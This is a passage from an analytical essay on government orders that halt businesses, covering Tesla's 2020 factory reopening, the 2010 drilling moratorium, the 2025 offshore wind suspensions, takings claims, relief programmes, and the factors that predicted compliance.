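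The approaching date explains the county's restraint well but not Musk's haste, since waiting another week would have done Tesla little harm. Tesla's need for cash and the state's change of policy better explain the timing, though Musk's hostility to the orders probably mattered too.

### What the infection figures show

Under its agreement with Tesla, the county received data on infections at the plant, but for nearly a year it refused to publish them, citing a federal health privacy law. PlainSite, a legal transparency website, obtained a table of the figures after a court ruling and posted it in March 2021. The table shows about 450 reported cases between May and December 2020, according to a Washington Post article in the Press Herald. Audacy's *Hundreds of COVID cases reported at Tesla's Fremont plant* (2021) puts the total at about 440. There were around 10 cases in May and 125 in December,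 when infections were rising across the country.

The 450 reported cases equal roughly 4.5 per cent of the factory's workforce of about 10,000. The table does not record where people were infected, so it does not show how many caught the virus at work. Judging whether the factory was dangerous would require comparing that rate with the rate over the same months among people of similar ages where its workers lived, or at a similar plant that stayed closed for longer.

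The effect of reopening on 11 May instead of 18 May is even harder to judge from these figures. Nearly all the cases came after the county had let every manufacturer open, so most would have occurred even if Musk had waited. The small number in May suggests that the extra week did not cause a large outbreak, but tests were scarce that spring, and people infected in the first week could have passed the virus on to others who tested positive in June.

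In early June the health department told the Post that it knew of no workplace infections affecting county residents. That statement did not cover the many Fremont employees who, according to Tesla's own complaint, lived in San Joaquin County. Some workers also doubted that the company was keeping its side of the deal. Two told CBS News that managers provided masks but did not enforce their use, and one said that colleagues disappeared from the line without explanation after someone fell ill.

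### Was defiance rewarded?

Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, thought Tesla had set a terrible precedent. In KQED's *Tesla Reopens, But Battle Between Carmaker and Alameda County Isn't Over* (2020) he said that a rich enough owner could defy an order and get what he wanted, while most people in business had to obey. He wanted the state to penalise the company, and he objected that workers who had used up their paid leave had to choose between going to the plant and losing their pay.

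Newsom saw the outcome as a sign of the "spirit of cooperation" between the county and Tesla. This is too generous to Musk, who had disrupted his own managers' talks with the county. But the two sides did settle within two days, on the date the county had already been discussing, and the county got its safety plan and case reports. It would probably have got the plan anyway, since the state required one from every manufacturer.

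Reich is right that Tesla escaped a penalty that smaller firms could not count on escaping. Jim Wunderman led the Bay Area Council, a business group that had urged the county to let Tesla reopen sooner, and even he told KQED that booksellers and florists "don't have the leverage Tesla had". Still, Musk gained only about a week of production by defying the order. The county also let shops sell goods for kerbside collection from 18 May, the day Tesla officially reopened, so a florist who had obeyed the order could reopen about a week after Tesla had restarted production.

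## Stopping work on federal leases: offshore drilling in 2010 and offshore wind in 2025

The Interior Department can suspend the leases of companies that drill or build on the federal seabed, whereas Alameda County had no contract with Tesla that it could suspend. The department needs legal grounds for a suspension. Under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, it can suspend work that poses "a threat of serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" to life, property or the environment. Its rules also let it suspend drilling so that operators can install safety equipment, and suspend wind leases for national security reasons.

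A company that thinks the reason is bad can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge checks only whether the agency considered the relevant facts and obvious alternatives and explained how its evidence led to its decision, not whether the halt was wise. Nearly all the rulings on drilling and wind depended on this test.

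### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the seabed, almost 5,000 feet down, for nearly three months. President Barack Obama gave Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, 30 days to report on what new safety measures offshore drilling needed.

Salazar delivered his report on 27 May and the next day ordered a six-month halt to drilling new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific. The department also stopped processing permits for such wells. Officials wrote to the operators of the 33 wells then being drilled, telling them to stop, and a notice to all leaseholders defined deepwater as anything over 500 feet. BP could keep drilling the relief wells meant to stop the leak, and existing wells could keep producing oil.

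Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels for nearly all of the 33 operators, sued on 7 June, and about forty other companies joined it. The leading plaintiffs owned vessels, shipyards and shore bases. The order was not addressed to them, but they had lost work because of it. They did not depend on the department for drilling permits.

### Why the judge blocked it

Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, 25 days after Salazar's order. He accepted in his *Order and Reasons* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010) that the department could suspend drilling, but he could not find a connection between its findings and the "immense scope" of the halt. Salazar's report covered what had gone wrong on one rig but did not analyse the danger from the other 33 wells, although most of the rigs had passed a government inspection since the explosion.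 It discussed the hazards of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the notice applied from 500 feet. The government explained the lower threshold by saying that drilling beyond 500 feet requires floating rigs. Feldman also saw no sign that Salazar had considered suspending rigs one at a time until each met the new safety rules.

The summary of the department's report also misleadingly implied that seven engineers had endorsed its recommendations. Five of them and three other experts publicly rejected the blanket halt. The draft they had reviewed proposed a narrower halt.

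The government had some evidence that the problem went beyond BP. In one study, three of six rigs failed a test of their shear rams, the blades that should cut through the drill pipe and seal a well in an emergency. Feldman asked in response whether all aeroplanes were dangerous because one was. The FAA came close to that view when it grounded the 737 MAX nine years later, but those aircraft shared one design, and Salazar had not explained what the 33 rigs had in common.

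A better argument for stopping everyone was that the spill had stretched the government too thin to cope with a second blowout, which would have applied to every well, however good its operator's record. Feldman gave this argument little more than a footnote, in which he called it a "disturbing admission". That was probably the weakest part of his ruling, but Salazar had not made the argument a main reason for the order, and judges normally review the reasons an agency gave when it acted.

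The companies also had to show irreparable harm. Some had already lost contracts, and Feldman predicted that more jobs would be lost and that idle rigs would move elsewhere in the world. He cited an estimate of 150,000 jobs directly related to offshore operations in the Gulf. That figure covers the whole industry, so it is a poor guide to how many jobs the halt would eliminate, because the Gulf's roughly 3,600 existing structures could keep producing.

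### The second moratorium

Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order. His department wrote to the 33 operators that the moratorium had no legal effect on them "at this time", but did not tell the rest of the industry. Six days after the ruling, an assistant secretary told company representatives in Washington that a second moratorium was coming. One representative took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting.

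The operators seem to have reached the same conclusion. On 8 July the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused to suspend Feldman's injunction, but invited Salazar to come back if he could show that drilling had begun or was about to. Four days later he withdrew the first moratorium and issued another. In its later opinion in the case, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), the appeals court found the two moratoriums the same "in scope and substance". The second differed in having a longer explanation and 618 more documents, which ran to over 6,000 pages. Feldman observed that the department could have made almost every point in the new order in May.

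The new order made the old dispute moot, so the appeals court dismissed the government's appeal on 29 September without deciding whether Feldman had been right. Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, a few weeks early. The halt had lasted 137 days from 28 May, and the injunction had given the companies a legal right to drill for only 20 of them. BP paid into a fund for rig workers left idle.

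Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011 and later ordered it to pay about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed him 2–1 in November 2012, then replaced its opinion in April 2013 with one that reached the same result. Judge Leslie Southwick agreed that the department had set out from the first day to get around the injunction. But he concluded that it had broken no clear command, because Feldman had barred it from enforcing the May moratorium but not from imposing a new one, "or even an identical" one.

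Judge Jennifer Elrod, dissenting, thought this would encourage parties to find creative ways around court orders, and the case supports her view. Southwick answered that a judge who wants to prevent a second order can write a broader injunction. He added that it would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had found that the department had no power to impose the moratorium. Hornbeck had argued that, but Feldman did not rule on it.

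### Empire Wind and Revolution Wind

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump stopped new offshore wind leasing and ordered a review of how the government had approved wind projects. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), the Interior Department agency that manages seabed leases, then used the review to stop two wind farms that already had full approval.

The first was Empire Wind, off New York, which had just started construction. BOEM's *Director's Order* (2025) of 16 April told the developer, the Norwegian company Equinor, to halt all offshore work while the agency reviewed feedback about the project's environmental analysis. The letter did not describe the feedback or give an end date. Equinor stopped work and did not sue. The government lifted the order in May, after what *Five for Five* (2026), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, calls a widely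 reported deal for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to support one or more gas pipelines. Such a deal has little to do with an environmental analysis, which makes the stated reason hard to believe.

Canary Media's *'Bonkers': DOI letter halts all five in-progress offshore wind farms* puts Equinor's loss from the pause at nearly $1 billion. Even if the pause had lasted to the end of May, that would be over $20 million a day, so the figure probably includes more than the cost of the delay itself. The developer of Revolution Wind, the next project ordered to stop, put its losses at just over $2 million a day.

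Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, was 80 per cent complete when the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) stopped it on 22 August 2025. Its owners, who include the Danish company Ørsted, had invested about $5 billion. BOEM's *Director's Order* (2025) cited unspecified national security concerns and possible interference with other uses of the sea. The government gave more detail in court. Ocean State Media's *The Feds Had Questions* describes two commitments that officials had allowed the developer to complete after approval, one to avoid disrupting federal fisheries surveys and one to the Defense Department. The government had a real complaint if the developer had missed them, but the order mentioned neither.

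The developer complied, then sued on 4 September. It argued that the order was arbitrary, that BOEM had no power to issue it, and that it should have had a hearing first. On 22 September Judge Royce Lamberth let work resume, calling the order "the height of arbitrary and capricious action". According to the Hartford Business Journal's *Judge orders Trump administration to lift Revolution Wind stop-work order*, he found the government had produced no new information to justify the order. The government did not appeal.

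### Five projects at once

On 22 December 2025 the Department of the Interior suspended all five large wind farms under construction in American waters, including Empire Wind and Revolution Wind. It said that the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, had found new security risks in classified reports. The department's *The Trump Administration Protects U.S. National Security by Pausing Offshore Wind Leases* (2025) gave one public explanation, that turbine towers and moving blades create radar "clutter" that can hide real targets and produce false ones.

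The new orders were legally more careful than the earlier ones. BOEM's December *Director's Order* (2025) to Empire Wind cited the rule on national security suspensions, set a 90-day limit that the agency could extend, and invited the developer to discuss ways of reducing the risk. All five developers stopped work but replied that the military had already studied their projects. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Offshore Wind Developers Stop Work and Explore Next Steps* reports that Ørsted, for example, had worked with the Defense Department office that checks whether energy projects interfere with military operations.

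The developers all sued, and all five won preliminary injunctions. The government showed the judges a sealed statement of its classified evidence and argued that they should defer to it almost completely on national security. It also argued that the harm was only financial and that the developers could recover their losses later by suing for breach of contract.

Four judges, two of them appointed by Republican presidents, heard the five cases, and none accepted this argument. Several were puzzled that BOEM had stopped construction but let finished turbines keep running, even though the supposed danger came from operating turbines. Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, is the clearest example. It had one turbine left to install, according to Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Recent Developments in U.S. Offshore Wind*, and the order exempted the 44 already generating power.

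Judges also asked why BOEM had waited about a month after its military briefing if the threat was urgent, and why it would not discuss remedies with the developers. The five letters were nearly identical, although the one to Empire Wind referred to "the particularized harm posed by this project". Lamberth, who heard two of the cases, ruled that "purportedly new classified information" was not a sufficient explanation, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine.

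The developers' strongest evidence of harm concerned the specialised vessels that offshore construction needs. A project that loses its slot with one may have to wait a long time for another. Ørsted, which had spent or committed more than $7 billion on Sunrise Wind, off New York, told Lamberth that it could lose a cable-laying vessel if work did not restart by 6 February. He ruled on 2 February. Insurance Journal's *Court Blocks Trump Halt on Last of 5 Suspended Offshore Wind Projects* (2026) reports that he noted that every court to consider the question had found the loss of such vessels to be irreparable harm.

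### How long the injunctions took

| Halt | Date of order | Lawsuit | Injunction | Days from order to injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling | 28 May 2010 | 7 June | 22 June | 25 |
| Revolution Wind, first order | 22 August 2025 | 4 September | 22 September | 31 |
| Revolution Wind, second order | 22 December 2025 | 2 January (added to existing suit) | 12 January | 21 |
| Empire Wind, second order | 22 December 2025 | 1 January | 15 January | 24 |
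| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | 22 December 2025 | 23 December | 16 January | 25 |
| Vineyard Wind | 22 December 2025 | 15 January | 27 January | 36 |
| Sunrise Wind | 22 December 2025 | 6 January | 2 February | 42 |

The courts ruled quickly by their own standards, between 10 and 27 days after each company sued. But every company stopped building for at least three weeks under an order that a judge then found probably unlawful. The companies caused some of the delay themselves. Vineyard Wind, for example, took 24 days to sue and then won in 12. In its first two letters, BOEM threatened only "additional corrective action", but a company with billions of dollars invested in a federal lease had a lot to lose by continuing to build.

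### What the courts asked for

The drilling and wind judges made much the same demand, that the agency connect its evidence to the particular operations it was stopping. Feldman objected to a single order covering 33 different wells, and some of the wind judges objected to the same letter being sent to five projects. How serious the danger was made surprisingly little difference. Salazar lost when oil was still pouring into the Gulf, on a record that included equipment tests and a safety review, while the wind orders rested mainly on evidence that the developers could not see.

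These judges ruled only on the department's explanations, not on how far its power to suspend a lease extends, so it was free to try again with better explanations. Salazar did so after 20 days. At Revolution Wind, the government tried again exactly three months after the first injunction, with a different security argument. According to E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*, the first argument had centred on electromagnetic emissions from the project's power cable, whereas the second relied on the new classified report.

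Salazar's second order worked and BOEM's did not, but this does not show courts had become stricter. The appeals court never ruled on whether the second drilling moratorium was lawful, and Salazar lifted it before Hornbeck's case reached a trial. The developers might have lost if the wind orders had come with a detailed study of each site. Troutman Pepper Locke makes a similar point and warns that the injunctions do not protect the projects from new orders on new grounds.

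### Where the wind farms stand

Construction resumed at all five projects after the injunctions. In March 2026 Revolution Wind began sending power to New England, and the government did not appeal the project's second injunction before the deadline. Storrow and Brugger (2026), in *DOJ declines to appeal injunction favoring Revolution Wind*, link the lack of an appeal to talks in Congress on faster permits for infrastructure. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, was one of the leading negotiators.

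Early in 2026, Vineyard Wind was about 95 per cent complete and Coastal Virginia almost 70 per cent. Dominion Energy, which is developing Coastal Virginia, had just put up the project's first turbine tower and expected to deliver power within weeks. Empire Wind was about 60 per cent complete and due to start operating in 2027. Sunrise Wind was roughly 45 per cent complete.

The government has since moved from halting construction to challenging the approvals for it. On 9 October 2026 the Justice Department asked a federal court to send Revolution Wind's construction and operations plan back to the Interior Department to reconsider whether the plan complied with the law. Natter and Chediak (2026), in *Trump Renews Battle to Upend Offshore Wind Farms in the US*, report that the administration has also spent $4 billion on settlements to buy out other offshore projects. Revolution Wind is now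 running at full capacity, according to Canary Media's *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational*, so a stop-work order would no longer achieve much there, but losing the approval could threaten the whole project.

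## Compensation and relief for halted businesses

The injunctions let the wind developers go back to work but did not repay them for the weeks they had lost. For that, on the government's own argument, they could sue for breach of contract. Most halted firms have no contract with the government, so their money has to come from one of four other places:

- compensation under the Constitution, which a firm gets by proving a taking in court
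- relief that a legislature chooses to give, in whatever amount and on whatever terms it likes
- replacement business, such as the war contracts that filled the car plants after February 1942
- payment by a private company whose fault led to the halt

Firms have very seldom won the first kind, and the reasons go back to the end of the First World War.

### Whisky and beer, 1919

On 21 November 1918, ten days after the armistice with Germany, Congress banned the sale of spirits for drinking. The ban was to start after 30 June 1919 and last until the army had demobilised. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries & Warehouse Co* (1919), a distiller argued that Congress had taken its whisky without paying. It pointed out that every other wartime law allowing the government to take or use property had provided for compensation. Justice Louis Brandeis listed those laws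 in a footnote. They covered factories, ships, railways, coal mines and telephone systems, and unlike the liquor ban, they all let the government seize or requisition property.

Brandeis reasoned that if a state could impose a restriction under its police power without paying compensation, the federal government could do the same under one of its own powers. The distillers still had their whisky and could export it or sell it for purposes other than drinking. They had also had seven months and nine days to sell it without any federal restriction. He thought this was long enough, partly because distilling had been illegal since September 1917 and stocks were low. Spirits in bonded warehouses fell from 159 million gallons in June 1918 to 72 million a year later. Some of the whisky was too young to sell well, but he attributed that to the nature of whisky rather than to the restriction.

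Three weeks later, in *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a ban that had taken effect immediately. On 28 October 1919 Congress had extended the prohibition to any beer containing at least half a per cent of alcohol. Jacob Ruppert, a New York brewery, had a stock of 2.75 per cent beer, which the government accepted for the purposes of the case was not intoxicating. Five justices refused compensation even for beer the company had already brewed. Brandeis called the loss "merely a lessening of value due to a permissible restriction". He added that Congress could not deal with some emergencies if it always had to allow a reasonable time before a ban took effect.

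Justice James McReynolds wrote for three of the four dissenters. By October 1919 the fighting had been over for almost a year, food was plentiful, and President Wilson had declared that the emergencies that might have justified prohibition were past. McReynolds could not see how destroying the value of a harmless drink would help a war that had ended. He was probably right, but this is mainly an objection to using the war power so late, and it would not have helped a brewer whom Congress had shut down in the middle of the war.

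### Why COVID-19 closures did not count as takings

Takings law was simpler when Brandeis wrote. The Congressional Research Service's chronology *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court* explains that before 1922 the court thought only appropriation or physical invasion could be a taking. Since then it has accepted that a rule about how owners use their property can also be a taking if it is severe enough. Under a test the court set out in 1978, judges weigh the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule upsets the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor, and the character of the government's action.

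Compensation claims for temporary halts do badly under this test because of a 2002 US Supreme Court case about land at Lake Tahoe. A planning agency had stopped building there from 1981 to 1984 while it wrote new rules, and the owners argued that a ban on all use of their land was automatically a taking, however short. The court disagreed and told judges to consider the property's whole life, not just the blocked years. A shop that closes for three months in a building with thirty years of use left has lost less than 1 per cent of that time.

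Business owners who sought compensation for COVID-19 closures mostly lost. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected such a claim in April 2020. In 2022, a federal appeals court rejected a Mississippi tanning salon's claim over a closure of about seven weeks. Another federal appeals court ruled against Michigan bowling alleys and skating rinks that year because states are generally immune from such claims in federal court. It did not decide whether the closures were a taking of property.

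The test works better for land than for restaurants. Land is still there when a moratorium ends, but a restaurant owes rent and wages throughout the closure and can fail over a sum that is tiny compared with the value of the building.

### The landlords' case

Landlords have got further with their claims. A group of them sued for compensation in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims in July 2021, a month before the Supreme Court ended the CDC's ban on evicting tenants for unpaid rent. The government argued that it owed nothing because the CDC had never had the power to issue the ban, although it had argued the opposite in other courts for as long as the ban lasted. The judge agreed with the government and dismissed the suit in 2022.

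The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, revived the suit by two votes to one in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). Judge Sharon Prost held that an unlawful act can still be "authorized" for a takings claim if the officials were doing their normal job in good faith and not defying an explicit prohibition by Congress. The CDC's job was to stop disease from spreading, the president had asked it to consider a ban, and Congress had extended the ban for a month. Without this rule, Prost wrote, officials could occupy someone's property, resist removal for months, and then refuse to pay on the ground that they should never have been there.

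Judge Timothy Dyk, dissenting, answered that an agency cannot gain a power by reasonably believing that it has one. He also thought an eviction ban was plainly not part of the CDC's normal work, since the agency had never issued one in the statute's 76 years. Considerable precedent supported him. But under his rule, owners who prove that the agency broke the law lose their claim to payment. Some judges had put the gold mine owners in the same position in 1956.

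Prost then had to decide what sort of taking the landlords alleged. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ruled that California took property from farm businesses by making them admit union organisers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. Prost could not see how that violated an owner's right to keep people out if making landlords house tenants who did not pay rent did not.

In June 2025, the full appeals court voted seven to three against rehearing the case. The takings-law blog post *Here's the latest in a case we've been following* (2025) quotes judges from both sides of the vote disagreeing about what "authorized" means. The government obtained an extension until 3 November to go to the Supreme Court, through the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025), but let the deadline pass. In *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*,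 Poist (2025) told members of the landlords' trade association that the case would return to the lower court to settle damages, and that other owners could join until August 2026.

According to the law firm Marzulla, the judges decided only that the landlords had a plausible claim that the ban was a taking, so the landlords still have to prove it. Poist overstates the ruling by describing it as a decision that the ban was a taking. Other federal courts have been less receptive. Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed* reports that in 2026 a Seattle judge dismissed a suit over state and city eviction bans because appeals courts generally do not treat rules for landlords and tenants as physical takings.

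Even if the landlords win, most halted businesses would gain little from *Darby*'s ruling on physical takings, because an order to close a factory does not put anyone inside it. Prost cited a 2015 ruling that the government must pay raisin growers if it takes part of their crop, but not if it forbids them to sell the same amount, even though they lose just as much. A halt order is like the ban on sales. Her ruling on "authorized" acts could matter more, because it would let a firm seek compensation for an unlawful halt if it could also show that the halt was severe enough to be a taking.

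### Relief that Congress chose to give

Car dealers in 1942 had no better claim in court than the brewers, so they went to Congress. The government had frozen their stock on 1 January, and some had borrowed to buy it. Later that year Congress passed a relief law that let the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the government's lending agency, lend against rationed goods or buy them. A loan gave dealers cash but left them in debt. Rationing helped more with the frozen cars because it gave dealers approved customers, and few of those cars were left by April 1944. Dealers got no replacement for the cars they would have sold if the factories had kept running.

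The Paycheck Protection Program, which Congress created on 27 March 2020, lent small firms about $800 billion through ordinary banks. The government forgave a loan if the firm spent most of it on wages. Lending began on 3 April, and the first $349 billion ran out in thirteen days. Congress added more money that month and again in December.

Raj Chetty and colleagues compared firms just small enough to qualify for the programme with larger ones in 2020, and estimated that it cost $377,000 for each job saved. Their comparison provides little evidence about very small firms, which had less cash to fall back on. David Autor and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2022, estimated that the programme preserved the equivalent of two to three million jobs for a year, at roughly $170,000 to $260,000 each. They also estimated that only 23 to 34 per cent of the money went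 to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went to owners, shareholders, lenders and suppliers.

The programme was so expensive because almost any small firm could get the money. Autor and colleagues argue that this was because the United States, unlike other rich countries, had no administrative system that could identify the firms in trouble. If Congress had delayed the aid until it built one, many firms would have closed for good.

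Landlords waited longer for relief. Congress approved $25 billion to cover unpaid rent in December 2020, nearly four months after the CDC's first eviction ban, and another $21.55 billion the following March. The money was slow to reach people, and the delay became a reason to prolong the halt. When the CDC issued its last ban in August 2021, President Joe Biden said it would probably allow more time to hand out the $45 billion.

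### Boeing and BP

Boeing compensated airlines for the 737 MAX aircraft they could not fly, as it wanted to keep them as customers. In July 2019, four months after the grounding, it set aside $4.9 billion after tax for this. By January 2020 its estimate had risen to about $8.3 billion before tax, some of which it expected to provide as discounts and services instead of cash. In January 2021, Boeing settled a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. The settlement included $1.77 billion for airlines, most of which Boeing had already set aside.

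Airline workers depended on their employers to share the money. Southwest put $125 million of its first settlement into staff profit-sharing. Its pilots' union, which estimated that its members had lost more than $100 million in pay, sued Boeing separately.

BP agreed on 16 June 2010, under pressure from President Obama, to pay $100 million to rig workers idled by the drilling moratorium. This was separate from its $20 billion fund for damage from the spill, and it did not cover the vessel crews and shipyards that had also lost work. A federal study that September estimated that the moratorium had temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf coast. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the oil pollution statute did not make BP liable for losses caused by the moratorium.

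### Did money buy compliance?

In most of these halts, firms had to stop before anyone had offered them money:

| Halt | When it took effect | Money | When it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory closures | 18 January 1918 | Wages from some employers, none from the government | During the closure |
| Car sales freeze | 1 January 1942 | Federal loans and purchases | Later in 1942 |
| Car production ban | 1 February 1942 | War contracts | Offered in January 1942 |
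| Gold mine closures | October 1942 | None | Supreme Court refused it in 1958 |
| Drilling moratorium | 28 May 2010 | BP's $100 million | Promised on 16 June 2010 |
| 737 MAX grounding | 13 March 2019 | Boeing's compensation | First set aside in July 2019 |
| COVID-19 closures | March 2020 | Paycheck Protection Program | From 3 April 2020 |
| Eviction ban | 4 September 2020 | Rental assistance | Voted on 27 December 2020 |

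The carmakers are the only clear exception, and they got orders for tanks and aircraft, not compensation. Replacement orders have advantages over a cheque, since they keep managers and workers together and give the government something for its money. But they require a plant that can make something else the government wants, which the gold mines could not do.

Firms may still have obeyed because they expected help later, which is plausible for the weeks after 27 March 2020, when firms knew that loans were coming. The Paycheck Protection Program can't be used to test this, because Congress did not make the loans depend on closing, and even firms in states that had closed nothing could get one. The loans probably made it easier for some owners to stay shut, but the lending figures don't show whether they did.

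The best direct evidence that money raises compliance concerns individuals rather than businesses. In February 2020 the Israeli researchers Moran Bodas and Kobi Peleg asked adults whether they would quarantine themselves after exposure to the coronavirus. About 94 per cent said they would if the state made up their lost wages, and fewer than 57 per cent if it did not. But they were predicting their own behaviour, and most had not faced the situation. Stefan Pichler and colleagues studied what happened after the US Congress gave many workers emergency sick pay. States where workers gained a new right to it had about 400 fewer confirmed cases a day than expected. This evidence is stronger because it measures results, though the researchers inferred from case counts that sick people stayed at home.

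Neither finding applies easily to a large company. Someone who cannot pay the rent may have no choice but to go to work ill, whereas an airline with hundreds of other aircraft can afford to obey a halt and risks its certificate if it does not. Money is most likely to affect compliance among small firms with little cash and no licence to lose, especially when a halt lasts for months.

### Should the government have to pay?

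Dyk warned in *Darby* that liability "will deter government programs", and estimated the government's exposure in that case alone at more than $50 billion. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Fed. Circ.'s Eviction Ban Ruling a Big Win for Landlords* also thought the ruling could discourage eviction bans and rent control. The worry is most serious when officials have to act on weak evidence. The FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX and owed no compensation. If it had faced a bill for billions of dollars, it might have wanted stronger evidence before acting.

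Having to compensate owners can make a government hesitate before halting an industry, and that hesitation can be useful. The War Production Board closed the gold mines after a brief discussion and gained very few copper miners by it. If the Board had expected to pay the owners, it would probably have asked first how many miners it would gain.

Both arguments assume that the official who signs the order feels the cost. The money for takings judgments against federal agencies usually comes from a permanent Treasury fund rather than the agency's budget, often after the officials have left. The law professor Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that governments respond much more to political consequences than to financial ones, so making them pay may not change their decisions in any predictable way. Officials may also hesitate over costs that the government would never have to pay, as the NRC did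 at Davis-Besse, according to its inspector general.

The fairness argument does not depend on how officials react. Prost quoted the Supreme Court's principle against the government "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens". The gold mine closures fit that description well, since a few towns lost their main employer for the sake of the whole country's copper supply.

Supporters of compensation also expect it to make a halt easier to sustain, because owners who are not going broke have less reason to sue or lobby. The evidence for this is weak. The gold mines stayed shut for nearly three years without payment, despite protests in the Senate, because there were too few owners to force a change. Landlords sued in July 2021 even though Congress had voted more than $46 billion for unpaid rent, but much of that money had not yet reached them, and prompt relief might have worked better.

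The fairness argument for compensation is much weaker when a firm created the danger itself. Few people would have wanted taxpayers to compensate Boeing for the MAX grounding. The airlines had done nothing wrong, but Boeing could compensate them. The harder cases are those like the furniture shops of 2020, where the owner was not at fault and neither was anyone else who could be made to pay.

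## What predicted compliance and defiance

Compensation does not explain why most halted firms obeyed. The table compares eleven halts on the features that might have mattered.

| Halt | Firms ordered to stop | Lead time | Penalty for carrying on | Needed approval anyway | Replacement income | Authorities agreed | Obeyed | Purpose met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, 1918 | Many thousands | About a day and a half | $5,000 fine, two years in prison | No | None | No | Mostly | A little |
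| Cars, 1942 | Under a dozen | 12 days | Loss of materials | No | War contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gold mines, 1942 | About 200 | 7 days for new ore, 60 for the rest | $10,000 fine, a year in prison | No | None | Mostly | Yes | Hardly |
| Reactors, 1979 | Four sites | 48 hours | Loss of licence | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | One | 36 hours | Loss of licence | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
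| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Operators of 33 wells | None | Loss of lease or permits | Yes | None | No | Yes | Partly |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Three US airlines | None | Fines, loss of certificate | Yes | Later, from Boeing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pennsylvania businesses, 2020 | Tens of thousands or more | 3 to 4 days | Citations | Mostly no | Later, federal loans | No | Probably mostly | Not known |
| Tesla's factory, 2020 | One of many | Hours | $1,000 fine and 90 days in jail for each day | No | None | No | No | Not known |
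| Offshore wind, December 2025 | Five projects | None | Unspecified "corrective action" | Yes | None | No | Yes | No |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | One | None | Loss of permit | Yes | City rides continued | Yes | Yes | Too early |

The dates and penalties come mostly from the orders and statutes, but the other columns needed some judgement. The gold mine figure is roughly the number that had lost priority for supplies, some of which were small enough to be exempt. Replacement income means money or work that a firm could count on when deciding whether to comply, so "later" marks help that arrived afterwards. Authorities "agreed" if no court, legislature or other government with a say over the business opposed the halt.

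A "yes" for obedience means that no known account describes a firm continuing the halted activity, which is weaker evidence than an inspection. Pennsylvania's entry is a guess, because the state did not enforce its orders aggressively and nobody seems to have counted violations.

"Purpose" means the aim officials stated, even if critics suspected a different one. Historians can disagree about whether a halt achieved it. According to the entry on Garfield in 1914-1918-online, the 1918 closures reduced the burden on the railways and freed coal for the ports, but Johnson found that congestion eased only slightly. Johnson's finding deserves more weight because he had daily counts of the ships coaled in New York. The drilling halt gets "partly" because the Interior Department wrote new safety rules during it, though nobody can tell whether those rules have prevented a blowout.

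### Licences and visible targets

In six of the eleven cases, firms needed continuing approval from the agency that stopped them, and in all six they obeyed. An airline that flew a grounded MAX would soon have had to ask the same agency for another approval. The drillers were cautious enough to stay idle even while an injunction allowed them to work.

A study of ordinary regulation points the same way. *Why Business Men Violate the Law* (Lane, 1953) reports on federal inspections under the minimum wage and overtime law in 1948. Inspectors found serious violations at 7 per cent of all the establishments they visited, but at only 2 per cent in alcohol and in heat, light, power and water, and 3 per cent in drugs. Governments had long supervised those industries closely for other reasons. Fear of losing a licence is probably not the whole explanation, because the wage inspectors could not take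 away a distiller's licence. Lane thought that firms used to regulation had learned how to stay within the rules.

Karl Manke, the Michigan barber, had a licence but reopened anyway. His shop had no other branch to bring in money while it was closed, whereas the airlines could fly other aircraft. The carmakers, the gold mines and most of the 1918 factories needed no licence but still stopped, so a licence isn't necessary for compliance either.

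Breaches are easy to detect when the targets are few and visible, but officials also need some way to respond. Tesla's factory was easy to watch, and it reopened anyway. Garfield could not watch thousands of factories, yet most of them closed. Visible firms can also cheat if the rule is harder to check than a complete stop. A factory under a complete ban should be silent, but one that exceeds a quota looks much the same from outside as one that meets it. Time reported that the Hurley Machine division of a Chicago company had a quota of 44,000 washing and ironing machines for one autumn and made 76,000. The autumn was almost certainly 1941, because the War Production Board banned civilian washing machines the following May. The Board shut down Hurley's production for six months.

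The effect of licences is hard to separate from that of visibility, because all six licensed cases also had few targets. Only the carmakers and Tesla had few targets and no licence at stake, and the carmakers complied while Tesla did not. The War Production Board controlled the carmakers' steel and rubber, but Alameda County controlled nothing Tesla needed to build a car.

### Rivals and end dates

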